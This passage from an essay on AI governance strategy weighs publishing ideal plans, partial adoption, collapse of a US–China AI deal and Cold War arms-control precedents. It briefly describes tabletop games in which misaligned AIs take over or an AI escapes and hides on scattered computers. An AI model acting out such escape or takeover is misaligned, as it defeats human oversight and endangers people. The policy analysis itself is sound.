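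Possibilists judge an act by the best course of action it could be part of, so they think the professor ought to accept, since he can accept and then write. Actualists judge an act by what would in fact happen if he did it, so they think he ought to decline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the dispute as whether facts about how people would freely act affect what they ought to do.

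Both views have awkward consequences. Possibilism implies that the professor should do something that will leave the book without a review. Actualism seems to excuse him from a duty because of his own laziness, so he has fewer duties the less reliable he is.

Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, hold that the professor ought to decline, but also that he ought to accept and write, since that would be better than anything else he could do. This looks like a contradiction, because he cannot both decline and accept. Their answer, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he ought to decline only because he would not write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that reason would no longer hold, and he would have done everything he ought to do. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) notes that they also separate how to evaluate options from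 how to choose which options to compare. "Should he accept?" and "Should he accept and write?" are different questions and can have different answers.

The same applies to a treaty. "Should the United States sign a deal with China?" is a different question from "Should the United States sign a deal and keep it?" A possibilist could answer yes to both, but an actualist who expected the government to sign and then cheat might answer no to the first and yes to the second.

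The professor's case is unusually simple because everyone knows what he will do. Suppose instead that he might write the review, and that his review is worth 10, the other reviewer's 6 and no review 0. He should then accept if his chance of writing it is above 60%. If a missing review did less harm, he could accept with a lower chance of writing it. For a treaty, the threshold depends on how much worse a broken deal would be than no deal.

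Strategists are also in a different position from the professor. They cannot sign treaties, so an actualist would judge their decision to publish a plan. If governments ignore the plan, the world may be no worse off. An actualist can therefore favour publishing a plan that governments will probably reject, provided that publishing it does enough good if somebody listens and little harm otherwise.

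One of Kokotajlo's reasons for publishing sounds possibilist. He told Axios that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. But he also hopes that publishing the plan will improve other proposals, which is how an actualist would defend it. Plan A's safeguards are actualist in spirit too, because Plan A does not assume that governments will keep their word.

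A tiered plan can include both kinds of advice. Its ideal plan corresponds to "accept and write", and its fallback to "if you are not going to write, decline". The two are consistent as long as readers notice that the fallback is conditional.

### Standards that nobody will meet

In *Utopophobia* (2020), the political philosopher David Estlund argues that a standard of justice is not false just because people are unlikely to meet it. People can have a duty to do something they almost certainly won't do, as long as it is possible. For example, a debtor who could pay but never will still owes the money. If Estlund is right, governments may have a duty to pursue Plan A even if critics are correct that it is politically naive.

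Estlund does not infer that people should start building institutions that need everyone's cooperation. Even if a society ought to build such an institution and follow its rules, building it could be a mistake if the society would not follow them, just as Professor Procrastinate might do better to decline a book review he would not write. Estlund's argument therefore supports stating an ideal openly but does not settle whether to campaign for it.

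In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of physics and biology, from soft ones, such as economic conditions, institutions and culture. A proposal that violates a hard constraint is infeasible. Soft constraints make a proposal more or less feasible, and people can change them over time.

The main obstacles to Plan A are soft, since verification is physically possible. But one critic quoted by Mowshowitz argues that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would never sign a deal that locked in American superiority. Another adds that the United States will insist on staying ahead. If both are right, there are currently no terms that both governments would accept, however good the verification.

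Mowshowitz replies that many agreements looked impossible until the pressure to make them became strong enough. He also points out that in January 2020 hardly anyone expected governments to soon respond to Covid by confining people to their homes and handing out trillions of dollars. He thinks better planning then would have been extremely valuable, even though most people would have dismissed it. The example shows that soft constraints can give way quickly, but not in which direction, and a crisis over AI could just as easily make the United States and China more hostile to each other.

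If a soft constraint makes a plan unlikely, working on that constraint may be a better use of time than promoting the plan. For Plan A, that could mean building trust between Chinese and American officials, or persuading each government that it has its own reasons to fear a loss of control. Either would also help with many other possible deals.

### Dignity and outs

On 1 April 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", a post addressed to people who think every plan is unlikely to work. He argued that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment in time, and that this makes it hard to stay motivated, since even doubling the chances of survival "will only take them from 0% to 0%". *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains the worry as one about human psychology, because when no option has a decent chance of success,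 people often do nothing instead of taking the option with the best chance.

Yudkowsky proposed aiming for a more dignified failure, with dignity measured in the log odds of survival. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from a 0.1% to a 0.2% chance of survival adds about one bit, and so does going from 50% to 67%, although the first gain is only 0.1 percentage points and the second is 17.

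Log odds always rise when the probability rises, so using them changes how progress feels but never which action is best for humanity's overall chance of survival. They can mislead a planner who applies them to one tier at a time. Raising survival under a race from 1% to 2% adds about one bit, while raising it under a deal from 72% to 80% adds about 0.6. But if the race has a 40% chance of happening and the deal 10%, the first improvement adds 0.4 percentage points to overall survival and the second adds 0.8.

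Yudkowsky also warned against planning around unlikely but convenient assumptions. Someone facing terrible odds is tempted to assume that one helpful thing will happen, such as alignment turning out to be easy, and then to make another assumption when the plan meets another obstacle. If each assumption has an independent one in five chance of being true, a plan that rests on one is useful in 20% of futures, and a plan that rests on three is useful in fewer than 1%. A commenter on Ladish's reply to the post recalled Yudkowsky saying that you can make about one such assumption before it becomes a bad idea.

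This criticism applies to *AI 2040*, but less than it may seem. The scenario assumes that its plan is adopted, but then estimates the chance that the plan fails anyway. Its weak point is that adoption requires several unlikely things to happen at once.

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, replied to Yudkowsky in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. "Play to your outs" comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an out is a card that could still save a losing player. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless they draw one of three particular cards from the 30 left in their deck. Playing cautiously to limit the damage is pointless, because they lose anyway in the other 90% of cases. Their best strategy is to play as if one of the three cards is coming and make sure that they can win with it.

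Ladish thought that Yudkowsky's strategy was the same as his own and objected mainly to the name. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives. A leading alignment researcher had told him they were less motivated because Yudkowsky constantly said that every plan would fail. Ladish wanted people to keep the grim odds in view and still try to win. He also warned that an out, meaning a remaining way to win, has to be real, and that people without one should look for one rather than talk themselves into the nearest substitute. He thought it legitimate to work on a single thing that has to go right, even if the rest of the plan probably won't.

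Several commenters thought the analogy would mislead people. A Magic player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who believes they have found the only out may accept terrible side effects to pursue it, and may wreck other outs without noticing. One commenter recommended making generally sensible moves unless you are extremely sure you know all your outs. Another worried that a hundred people playing to different outs would work at cross purposes. Ladish answered that he did not know of any outs himself, and was working on things an out might require in the hope that somebody would find one.

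How much this applies to a tiered plan depends on how bad the default path is. At Lifland's estimate of 25% survival under the race, modest improvements to the race can be worth as much as a campaign for the deal. But if survival under the race is 1% and the race has a 40% chance of happening, doubling survival under it adds only 0.4 percentage points to overall survival. A campaign could match that by moving less than 0.6 points of probability from the race to the deal. A strategist with those beliefs has good reason to put nearly all their effort into the ideal plan.

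MIRI moved in roughly that direction in January 2024, when it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its own research. It saw candid communication partly as a way to bring its views into the Overton window, the range of ideas considered politically acceptable.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement applied Ladish's idea to *AI 2040*. He thought a sudden surge of political will was one of the most likely ways for humanity to get lucky, so people should have a plan ready that could save them. But he didn't think Plan A was that plan. Because it lets researchers publish their methods, he expected somebody to discover an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, which restrictions on giant data centres would not stop. He wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research itself. A member of the team replied that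 this would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but that he was open to it if the political will appeared and somebody found a way to limit the harm.

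## What happens if the ideal plan is partly adopted, or collapses?

Lifland's estimate of a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A assumes that governments attempt the whole plan. A government could instead adopt only the parts it likes, or sign the whole deal and abandon it a few years later. In an endorsement reprinted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt calls the plan reasonably robust to partial or poor implementation, because verification and very strong transparency help a lot by themselves. An old result in economics gives a reason to check that claim.

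### The theorem of the second best

Economists have a list of conditions that together make an economy efficient, such as every price equaling the cost of producing one more unit. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that meeting more of these conditions isn't necessarily better than meeting fewer. If an economy cannot meet one of them, meeting all the others is generally not the best option, and may make things worse.

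Suppose a factory is the only seller of a chemical, and its waste pollutes a river. Buyers value the first tonne at $100 and each further tonne at $1 less. A tonne costs $20 to make and does $30 of damage to the river, which the factory doesn't pay for. A tonne is worth making only if a buyer values it at more than $50, so the ideal output is 50 tonnes. The factory makes 40, because selling more would lower its price. A reformer could let in competitors, tax the pollution at $30 a tonne, or do both.

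| Reform | Tonnes sold | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | $1,200 |
| Competition only | 80 | $800 |
| Pollution tax only | 25 | $938 |
| Both | 50 | $1,250 |

Introducing both competition and the tax is better than doing nothing, but introducing only one of them is worse than doing nothing. Competition alone doubles output, and the last 30 tonnes cost more than they are worth. The monopoly had been limiting pollution by keeping output low, so ending it without the tax increases pollution. The tax alone makes the factory cut an output that was already too low.

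Partial reform often does help. If the factory hardly polluted, competition alone would be an improvement. But to tell whether a proposal would help, a reformer has to look at how the ideal conditions interact, rather than count how many of them it meets.

### Hills, peaks and wine

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus pictured possible societies as points on a landscape, where similar societies lie close together and more just ones stand higher. A reformer can climb a nearby hill or head for a higher, more distant peak, which may mean going down through a valley first. People know most about societies like their own, so they can judge the hill fairly well but have to guess at the peak. The reformer wouldn't face this choice if the landscape were a single smooth mountain, because every step uphill would lead towards the top.

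For an American president, domestic regulation is easier to achieve than Plan A but less beneficial. Greenblatt thinks that proposals close to Plan A are still good, and that a badly executed version could improve over time. The first claim could be true even if every route from the present to Plan A would make things worse before making them better.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, doubted that reformers need to identify the ideal. People can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Denali without knowing that Everest is the world's highest mountain. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he also argued that an ideal is a poor guide to ranking the alternatives, because the option most like it may not be the next best. Someone whose favourite is red wine may prefer white to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red.

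*AI 2040* mostly follows Sen's advice. It estimates how each course would turn out, so its ranking of domestic regulation above a race would stand even if Plan A were a bad idea. But it gives no estimate for most of the mixtures a government might produce by adopting only part of Plan A.

### Plan A in pieces

Verification equipment is the easiest part to judge, because it does little harm by itself. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the first generation of hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that building it into a new data centre would add about 0.1–1% to the price. The devices have little to verify until governments agree on limits. But if governments signed a deal without the devices in place, he expects existing data centres might have to stand idle for 6 to 18 months.

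Tracking chips is different, because doing it badly can be worse than not doing it, a small example of the problem of the second best. The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Kokotajlo worries that even the Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips are. If so, it couldn't prove that it was complying with a deal, even if it wanted one, and the Americans would suspect a secret project. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

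Even without a slowdown, full transparency would help expose dangerous practices and hidden agendas. Ordinary disclosure is much weaker. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks at four leading companies, its staff had to show in advance why each question mattered, and the companies could redact their answers. These limits left little room to find problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

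But publishing everything during a race would also remove the leading company's advantage. Under Plan C, that company gives up some of its lead to work on safety, which it couldn't do if competitors could copy each advance as it appeared. Still, companies would have less reason to race for new algorithms if they couldn't keep them secret. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and a government that regretted the policy couldn't make the published research secret again. Kokotajlo thinks the loss to China would be smaller than it looks, since Chinese intelligence probably gets much of this research already.

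The opposite combination, a slowdown without full transparency, is probably more likely. Kokotajlo thinks total research transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan to happen, and some of his co-authors thought normal auditing would be good enough. He doesn't trust monthly audits, because a company could do something dangerous as soon as the auditors left, or pass it off as harmless safety research.

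In one tabletop exercise run by Kokotajlo's team, the players limited the compute available for AI development but couldn't see how companies used it. Because the limits were crude, the players set them very low. Few people could work with advanced AIs, the AIs couldn't do much safety research, and after several years the players were hardly better prepared than at the start. Then a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls that something similar happened in roughly two of the ten or so Plan A games. This is weak evidence, because two games is a small number and the people running them already favoured transparency, but it shows how a slowdown could last for years without making anyone safer.

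Without verification, two rivals who promise to stop have good reason to cheat, if only because each expects the other to. One country can limit its own companies without this problem. Kokotajlo suggests requiring American companies to spend 80% of their compute on serving customers and 20% on research and training, compared with perhaps half on each now. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50% and says it would be easy to enforce. China would catch up only a little, because so much of its progress comes from copying American companies. That argument gets weaker as the gap closes, so it supports a modest slowdown better than a long one.

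### Governments choose which parts to keep

Governments are more likely to keep the parts of a plan that serve their own interests, which is why the authors fear that Plan B would turn into sabotage without a slowdown. A president who wants to win the race could easily support sabotaging China's AI programme without wanting to spend the resulting lead on safety, which would appeal to a president who fears the technology. Lifland gives Plan B a 50% chance of avoiding a takeover, twice his estimate for the race, but the improvement depends on what American developers do with the extra time. If they kept going at full speed, the United States would face much the same danger from its own AIs, along with a higher risk of war.

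Plan A is open to a similar distortion. It requires governments to monitor data centres but also to protect customers' private conversations. One critic argued that any plan of this kind has a nearly identical version in which the governments in charge keep more power for themselves, and that they would always prefer that version. Without the privacy rules, Plan A would be just as good at preventing secret training, and better for spying on citizens. Kokotajlo replied that the other plans, apart from a shutdown, are worse in this respect, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. This is a reason to prefer Plan A to a race, but it doesn't make the distortion less likely.

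### When a deal breaks down

Lifland estimates a roughly 35–40% chance that an international deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years, with the two outcomes about equally likely, though he is very unsure of the figure. Under Plan A, reaching AI at the level of top human experts also takes about five years.

Collapse wouldn't simply return the world to its starting point. In Plan A, governments hold back software progress while companies keep building data centres. Somebody who broke the deal would have far more chips than anyone had when it began. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes takeoff about five times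 as fast, so:

speed-up by 2033 = 5 × 5 = 25

speed-up by 2040 = 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625

A takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo's rougher guess, that a hundred times as much compute makes research ten times as fast, gives about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take time however many chips are available. This makes the shortest estimates doubtful, but even a two-month takeoff would leave little time to correct mistakes.

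Dangerous algorithms accumulate during the deal, as chips do. Companies publish new algorithms, and governments forbid the use of those they consider too dangerous. Anyone who cheats could start using all the forbidden ones at once. More companies and countries could also join a renewed race, since Plan A helps them catch up. Davidson particularly worries that China might win, having caught up on algorithms and nearly caught up on compute.

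Kokotajlo expects that after a few years of the deal, scientists would understand alignment better and more people would take the danger seriously. He concludes that if the deal then collapsed, the world would be no worse off than if governments had never signed it, and perhaps somewhat better off. But he assumes that governments would probably destroy the new data centres as the deal fell apart.

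How much the build-up matters also depends on how dangerous the race would have been without the deal. Suppose the deal has a 40% chance of collapsing, and the chance of survival (avoiding a takeover) is 80% if it holds. Overall survival is then at least 48%, even if every collapse ends in a takeover. Kokotajlo puts survival under the race at 10%, so he could accept that risk. Greenblatt puts it at 55%, so on these numbers he should favour the deal only if survival after a collapse is above 17.5%.

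### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's remedy is to enable each government to destroy the other's new data centres, by putting switches in the chips and building the data centres abroad. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who argued that states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such project. Plan A goes further because both governments agree in advance to make themselves vulnerable.

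Davidson doubts that they would act in time. If detection takes several days, a very fast takeoff might be over by then, or the cheat might have copied its AIs to somewhere safe. The cheat could also send troops to defend its data centres, or secretly disable the switches. The arrangement gets complicated with more than two advanced countries. If the United States could reach some of Europe's data centres and China could reach others, the Americans would need China's help to stop a European project.

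Davidson's biggest worry is that a government able to destroy the data centres would choose not to. Fear of retaliation prevents a first strike in nuclear deterrence, but here the first strike is the punishment for cheating, so the same fear protects the cheat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own in retaliation, or hold back and join the race. Striking might even weaken China's position, because both countries keep their pre-deal chips in storage, safe from destruction, and most of those are American. Davidson calculates that destroying the other chips on both sides would cut China's compute from about half of America's to about a tenth.

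The two governments would also have to destroy more than data centres. A government that cheated could soon rebuild if its chip factories and robots were intact, so Plan A makes those vulnerable to the rival too. By the mid-2030s, chip factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the punishment without waiting for human approval, but governments would then have to trust AIs with the decision during a dispute over whether AIs are safe.

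Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and says this is intentional. Nobody should destroy data centres over a tariff, so governments would use the threat only against something they feared more than that cost, and settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. He accepts that they might let a cheat go ahead if they thought its project was probably safe. He argues that the risk would then be lower than in today's race, and that several years of slower progress would have helped people to judge it. But governments respond to the danger they perceive, and Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail through regulators approving a dangerous system by mistake.

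Another critic pointed out that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for weeks about whether an AI project had become dangerous, and Plan A has no procedure for settling the dispute. A leader considering the deal would have to leave the economy vulnerable to a rival's attack without knowing what might provoke one.

Davidson leans towards the reverse arrangement, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, a cheat would need years to build more chips. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers his own version, because governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm, and because new kinds of software are more likely than extra chips to break existing safety methods. Spare compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient designs, such as AIs that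 reason in readable text. Davidson replies that governments could start by restricting chips and change their minds later, whereas a government that has allowed a huge build-up will be very reluctant to tear it down.

### Slow down or shut down?

The possibility of collapse is also central to the dispute between supporters of Plan A and supporters of Plan S, the shutdown. Lifland considers Plan S a big improvement on Plans B, C and D, but he prefers Plan A mainly because the deal might break down after, say, three years. If that happened under Plan S, people would have gained time but far less alignment research than under Plan A, where increasingly capable AIs would have spent those years working on it.

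He also guesses that Plan A would last longer, because better AIs could help build technology that makes the deal more stable. He isn't confident, since AI progress could be destabilising in other ways. Kokotajlo adds that legitimate projects could adjust their speed to stay ahead of a secret one. If they paused for decades, a secret project would eventually overtake them.

Supporters of Plan S think it would be easier to carry out than Plan A. Governments would have one rule, that nobody trains a more powerful AI without a very strong consensus that it is a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators in many countries would have to spend many years making fine judgements about which systems are safe, while companies press them to let development continue. One supporter of Plan S thought Plan A makes sense only if governments become surprisingly competent. Some also doubt that AIs would speed up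 the hardest parts of alignment research, and argue that building expert-level AI would go past a natural stopping point. They cite human cloning as a technology the world has managed to leave alone. But cloning is a weak precedent, because it never promised anything like the money or military power that AI does.

Both sides could agree on which facts would settle the matter. Lifland thinks Plan S would be about as good as Plan A, and possibly better, if a halt could last for decades. He would still want to build superintelligence eventually, probably within 30 to 100 years. If alignment research needs AIs much more capable than today's, a short halt achieves little. The aftermath of a collapse matters too. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research that would be published under Plan A, so anyone who cheated would have fewer new algorithms to use.

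Soares thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that leads to a shutdown, but that people are more likely to press on regardless. He thinks switching to a shutdown would take unusual competence and luck. In three or four of about a hundred games in Kokotajlo's exercises, an AI escaped, and the frightened governments agreed to shut down most data centres and start again slowly. By then the AI was hiding on scattered computers, and at least one government had a secret project of its own.

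The switch would also get harder each year, because a president who wanted to stop would have to give up more of the growth from AI. Governments that began with a shutdown could move to Plan A more easily, though they would have to agree to the shutdown without the evidence Soares hopes for.

### A test for ideal plans

Someone who publishes an ideal plan can prepare for partial adoption by listing its parts and asking what each would do without the others. Some parts are good alone, some work only in combination, and some are harmful alone. For Plans A and B, the list might look like this:

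| Part | Effect if adopted alone | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Good | Nothing else |
| Verification devices | Harmless, with little immediate benefit | Limits to verify |
| A modest domestic slowdown | Probably good | A lead over China |
| Publication of all AI research | Uncertain | Limits on how companies use it |
| A long pause in software progress while compute grows | Harmful if it ends suddenly | A credible way to remove the extra compute |
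| The power to destroy a rival's data centres | Harmful | Agreed rules for using it |
| Sabotage of a rival's AI programme | Harmful | A slowdown at home |

Several of these entries are judgement calls. Somebody who thinks a race would almost certainly end in disaster, for instance, would worry less about the growth in compute. But the list suggests an order of work. Governments can start on the parts at the top now, even if they never get any further. For the parts at the bottom, negotiators could make each part conditional on the ones it depends on, so that no company may build a new data centre until both governments have agreed on when they may destroy it.

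## What did ambitious arms control proposals achieve?

After 1945, American and Soviet leaders repeatedly offered each other sweeping arms control deals that their own advisers expected the other side to refuse. Most failed at first, but several became treaties, sometimes decades later and usually in a smaller form. These offers are the closest precedent for Plan A, which also requires two rivals to open their most sensitive facilities to each other.

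A treaty may resemble an old proposal without having been influenced by it. Governments may have signed it because technology had changed, or because a new leader wanted a deal on almost any terms. Crediting the proposal requires showing that governments would have acted differently without it.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world could control atomic energy. The committee's technical advisers, led by David Lilienthal, included Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. By March they had written the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

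The advisers thought that inspections alone could not stop a government from secretly making bombs. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would have a big lead if the system collapsed. Plan A uses a variation on this idea when it puts data centres in Mongolia and Canada.

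Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find every sign that the advisers believed the plan in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) could work, though the report's foreword passes on their view that it was only "a place to begin". The plan had one serious technical weakness. The advisers hoped to make reactor fuel useless for bombs by mixing something into it, but other scientists soon objected that this was impractical.

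President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, so he changed the terms. In his speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan*, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which no country could veto. The Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its resources as a first step, while the United States kept its bombs until a late stage, so the Americans could learn what they wanted and then withdraw. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets held only two cards, the state of their research and the size of their uranium reserves, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

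Five days after the speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out a system of control. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviets had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

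### Did Baruch want a refusal?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American government had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda. Historians disagree about whether Baruch meant the plan to fail from the start. Some think he designed it as propaganda. He may also have wanted to be seen as its author, to limit the danger if the Soviets cheated, and to keep mining in private hands.

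The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) record what Baruch's team told American military officers that August. John Hancock, one of Baruch's deputies, said the team did not intend to compromise on the plan's basic principles, which he considered the minimum for a workable system. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project to build the bomb, wanted the talks to convince the world that the offer was fair, whether or not the Russians seemed likely to accept it. Nobody at the meeting described the offer as a trick, but Groves thought that if the Russians refused, the United States could count on support for whatever it did next, especially from American scientists.

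Baruch also had to satisfy the Senate. According to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once he had given a written assurance that there would be no treaty and no disclosure of secrets without safeguards. The terms that the Soviet government found unreasonable may have been the only ones the Senate would approve.

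Acheson thought that Baruch had made a bad mistake by insisting on enforcement. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the UN, reports Acheson as saying in November 1946 that no authority could enforce a treaty against a great power. If the Soviets broke it, the world would divide into two blocs and go to war, just as it might without a treaty. He thought Baruch had got the country into "an insoluble problem". The veto clause was worth little, because any country could still declare war on a violator, but it was hard to drop because Baruch had told the American public that it was essential.

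A negotiator who badly wanted an agreement would have looked for a way to give up that clause. Baruch's refusal suggests that he was willing to go without an agreement, but not that he meant to prevent one.

Better terms would probably have failed too. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The historian David Holloway, drawing on Stalin's files, writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin followed the talks closely but may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe add that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like a threat to their survival. Many Americans also saw little need for a deal. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to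 build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949.

### What the plan left behind

Baruch's team had no fallback, partly by choice. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another deputy, told the August meeting that they should not even contemplate one. He feared that if they later proposed an alternative, many people would conclude that they had made the first plan unacceptable on purpose and really wanted an atomic alliance against Russia. Baruch said he would be interested in another plan only if it was stronger than the one he had.

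This left the government unprepared when the talks stalled. According to State Department minutes from 1947, Secretary of State George Marshall said that the United States should not break off the talks until it had decided what to do next. At the same meeting, another cabinet member, Kenneth Royall, would not accept the Baruch Plan as the basis of American policy. Acheson had privately told Ross his own fallback, which was that the United States should patiently keep seeking an accommodation but be prepared to fight the Soviet Union in 10 or 15 years if that failed.

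The plan did affect what the Soviets said in public. In October 1946 one of their scientific advisers warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Just over two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. He did not slow work on the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of nuclear weapons at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

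Americans saw the failed offer as evidence of their good faith. When Truman (1947) accepted Baruch's resignation, he called the ten-to-nothing vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, Americans believed from then on that they had shown their willingness to abolish nuclear weapons and that only the Soviets stood in the way. A failed offer can therefore make an arms race easier to justify.

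The same entry credits the plan with the basic principles of today's rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. There is some truth in this. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, calls the IAEA a weaker version of the authority planned in 1946. It regulates and inspects nuclear materials but does not own the mines. Owning them would have been impossible anyway, because uranium had turned out to be much more common than people thought in 1946.

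So governments kept the inspections and dropped the international ownership. IAEA inspectors have made weapons programmes harder to hide, so Acheson was too pessimistic when he told Ross that inspecting only one or two of the three stages, from mining to final use, would be "simply worthless". But he had reason to worry about half-measures, because France, India and Pakistan built weapons after receiving help with peaceful nuclear technology under Eisenhower's programme, as Summerscales notes.

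### Open Skies

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, before the IAEA existed, Eisenhower also proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Time called this a bold plan for aerial surveillance of all military installations, including nuclear ones.

Eisenhower said years later that he had been sure the Soviets would refuse. The advisers who developed the idea thought the United States would gain either way, by getting photographs of a closed society or by showing the world that the Soviets had something to hide. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told Eisenhower on the day he proposed the plan that it was a device for spying. His objection had some merit, because the Soviets could already learn a lot about American bases from published maps and newspapers and so had less to gain from the exchange.

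The fallback was the U-2, a secret spy plane whose development Eisenhower had approved in 1954. From 1956 it photographed Soviet territory without permission. After the Soviets shot one down in 1960, satellites took over, and in 1972 the two governments promised not to interfere with the satellites they used to check on arms agreements. Summerscales credits satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling with breaking the long deadlock over inspection. The superpowers had obtained much of what Open Skies would have given them without agreeing to the proposal.

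President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in 1989 and credited Eisenhower with it. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader by then, had accepted foreign inspectors on Soviet soil in a 1986 agreement on military exercises. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992.

Eisenhower's offer gave the treaty its name and its central idea, but Moscow's later willingness to accept foreign aircraft had much more to do with Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War. By then, satellites had made the flights less useful to the two countries that negotiated hardest over them in the 1950s, though countries without satellites benefited. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

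### General and complete disarmament

In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for abolishing national armies. The negotiators were John McCloy, who had served on Acheson's committee in 1946, and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin. Countries would keep only the forces they needed for internal order and for a UN peace force. They would disarm in stages, under international control, so that no country gained an advantage at any point.

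Neither government behaved as if it expected to carry out the agreement. The Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing three weeks before it, and exploded the largest bomb in history less than six weeks afterward. McCloy and Zorin had also left out the hardest question, which was whether inspectors could check the weapons each side still had as well as the ones it destroyed. The Americans wanted these checks, but the Soviets regarded them as spying.

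The superpowers did reach a narrower agreement, on nuclear tests. In August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties in Geneva. Their preferred treaty banned all tests and had inspectors visit suspicious sites. Their fallback allowed underground tests but banned those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect without inspectors.

Moscow rejected both. Talks on the complete ban then stalled because the Americans asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three at most. By the following summer, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, Khrushchev was ready to accept a ban without inspections. Because a draft already existed, negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks.

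The grand plan for disarmament had little to do with this success. People had been demanding an end to nuclear tests since 1954, when fallout from an American bomb poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and formal talks on a ban had begun in 1958. But to negotiate general disarmament, the superpowers set up a committee of eighteen nations, where diplomats discussed the test ban and later worked out the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

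The partial ban greatly reduced fallout. It probably also reduced the pressure for a complete ban, because people feared the tests much less once they could no longer see them or breathe in the fallout. The two superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Governments did not sign a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeats the language of 1961. It commits every member to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and on a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", but sets no deadline. Countries without nuclear weapons, including Mexico, pushed for this commitment in return for giving up the right to build them. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached roughly 70,000 weapons, and then fell to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended. Other governments can cite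 Article VI when they press the nuclear powers to disarm, but there is not much evidence that it made those powers do so.

### The zero option

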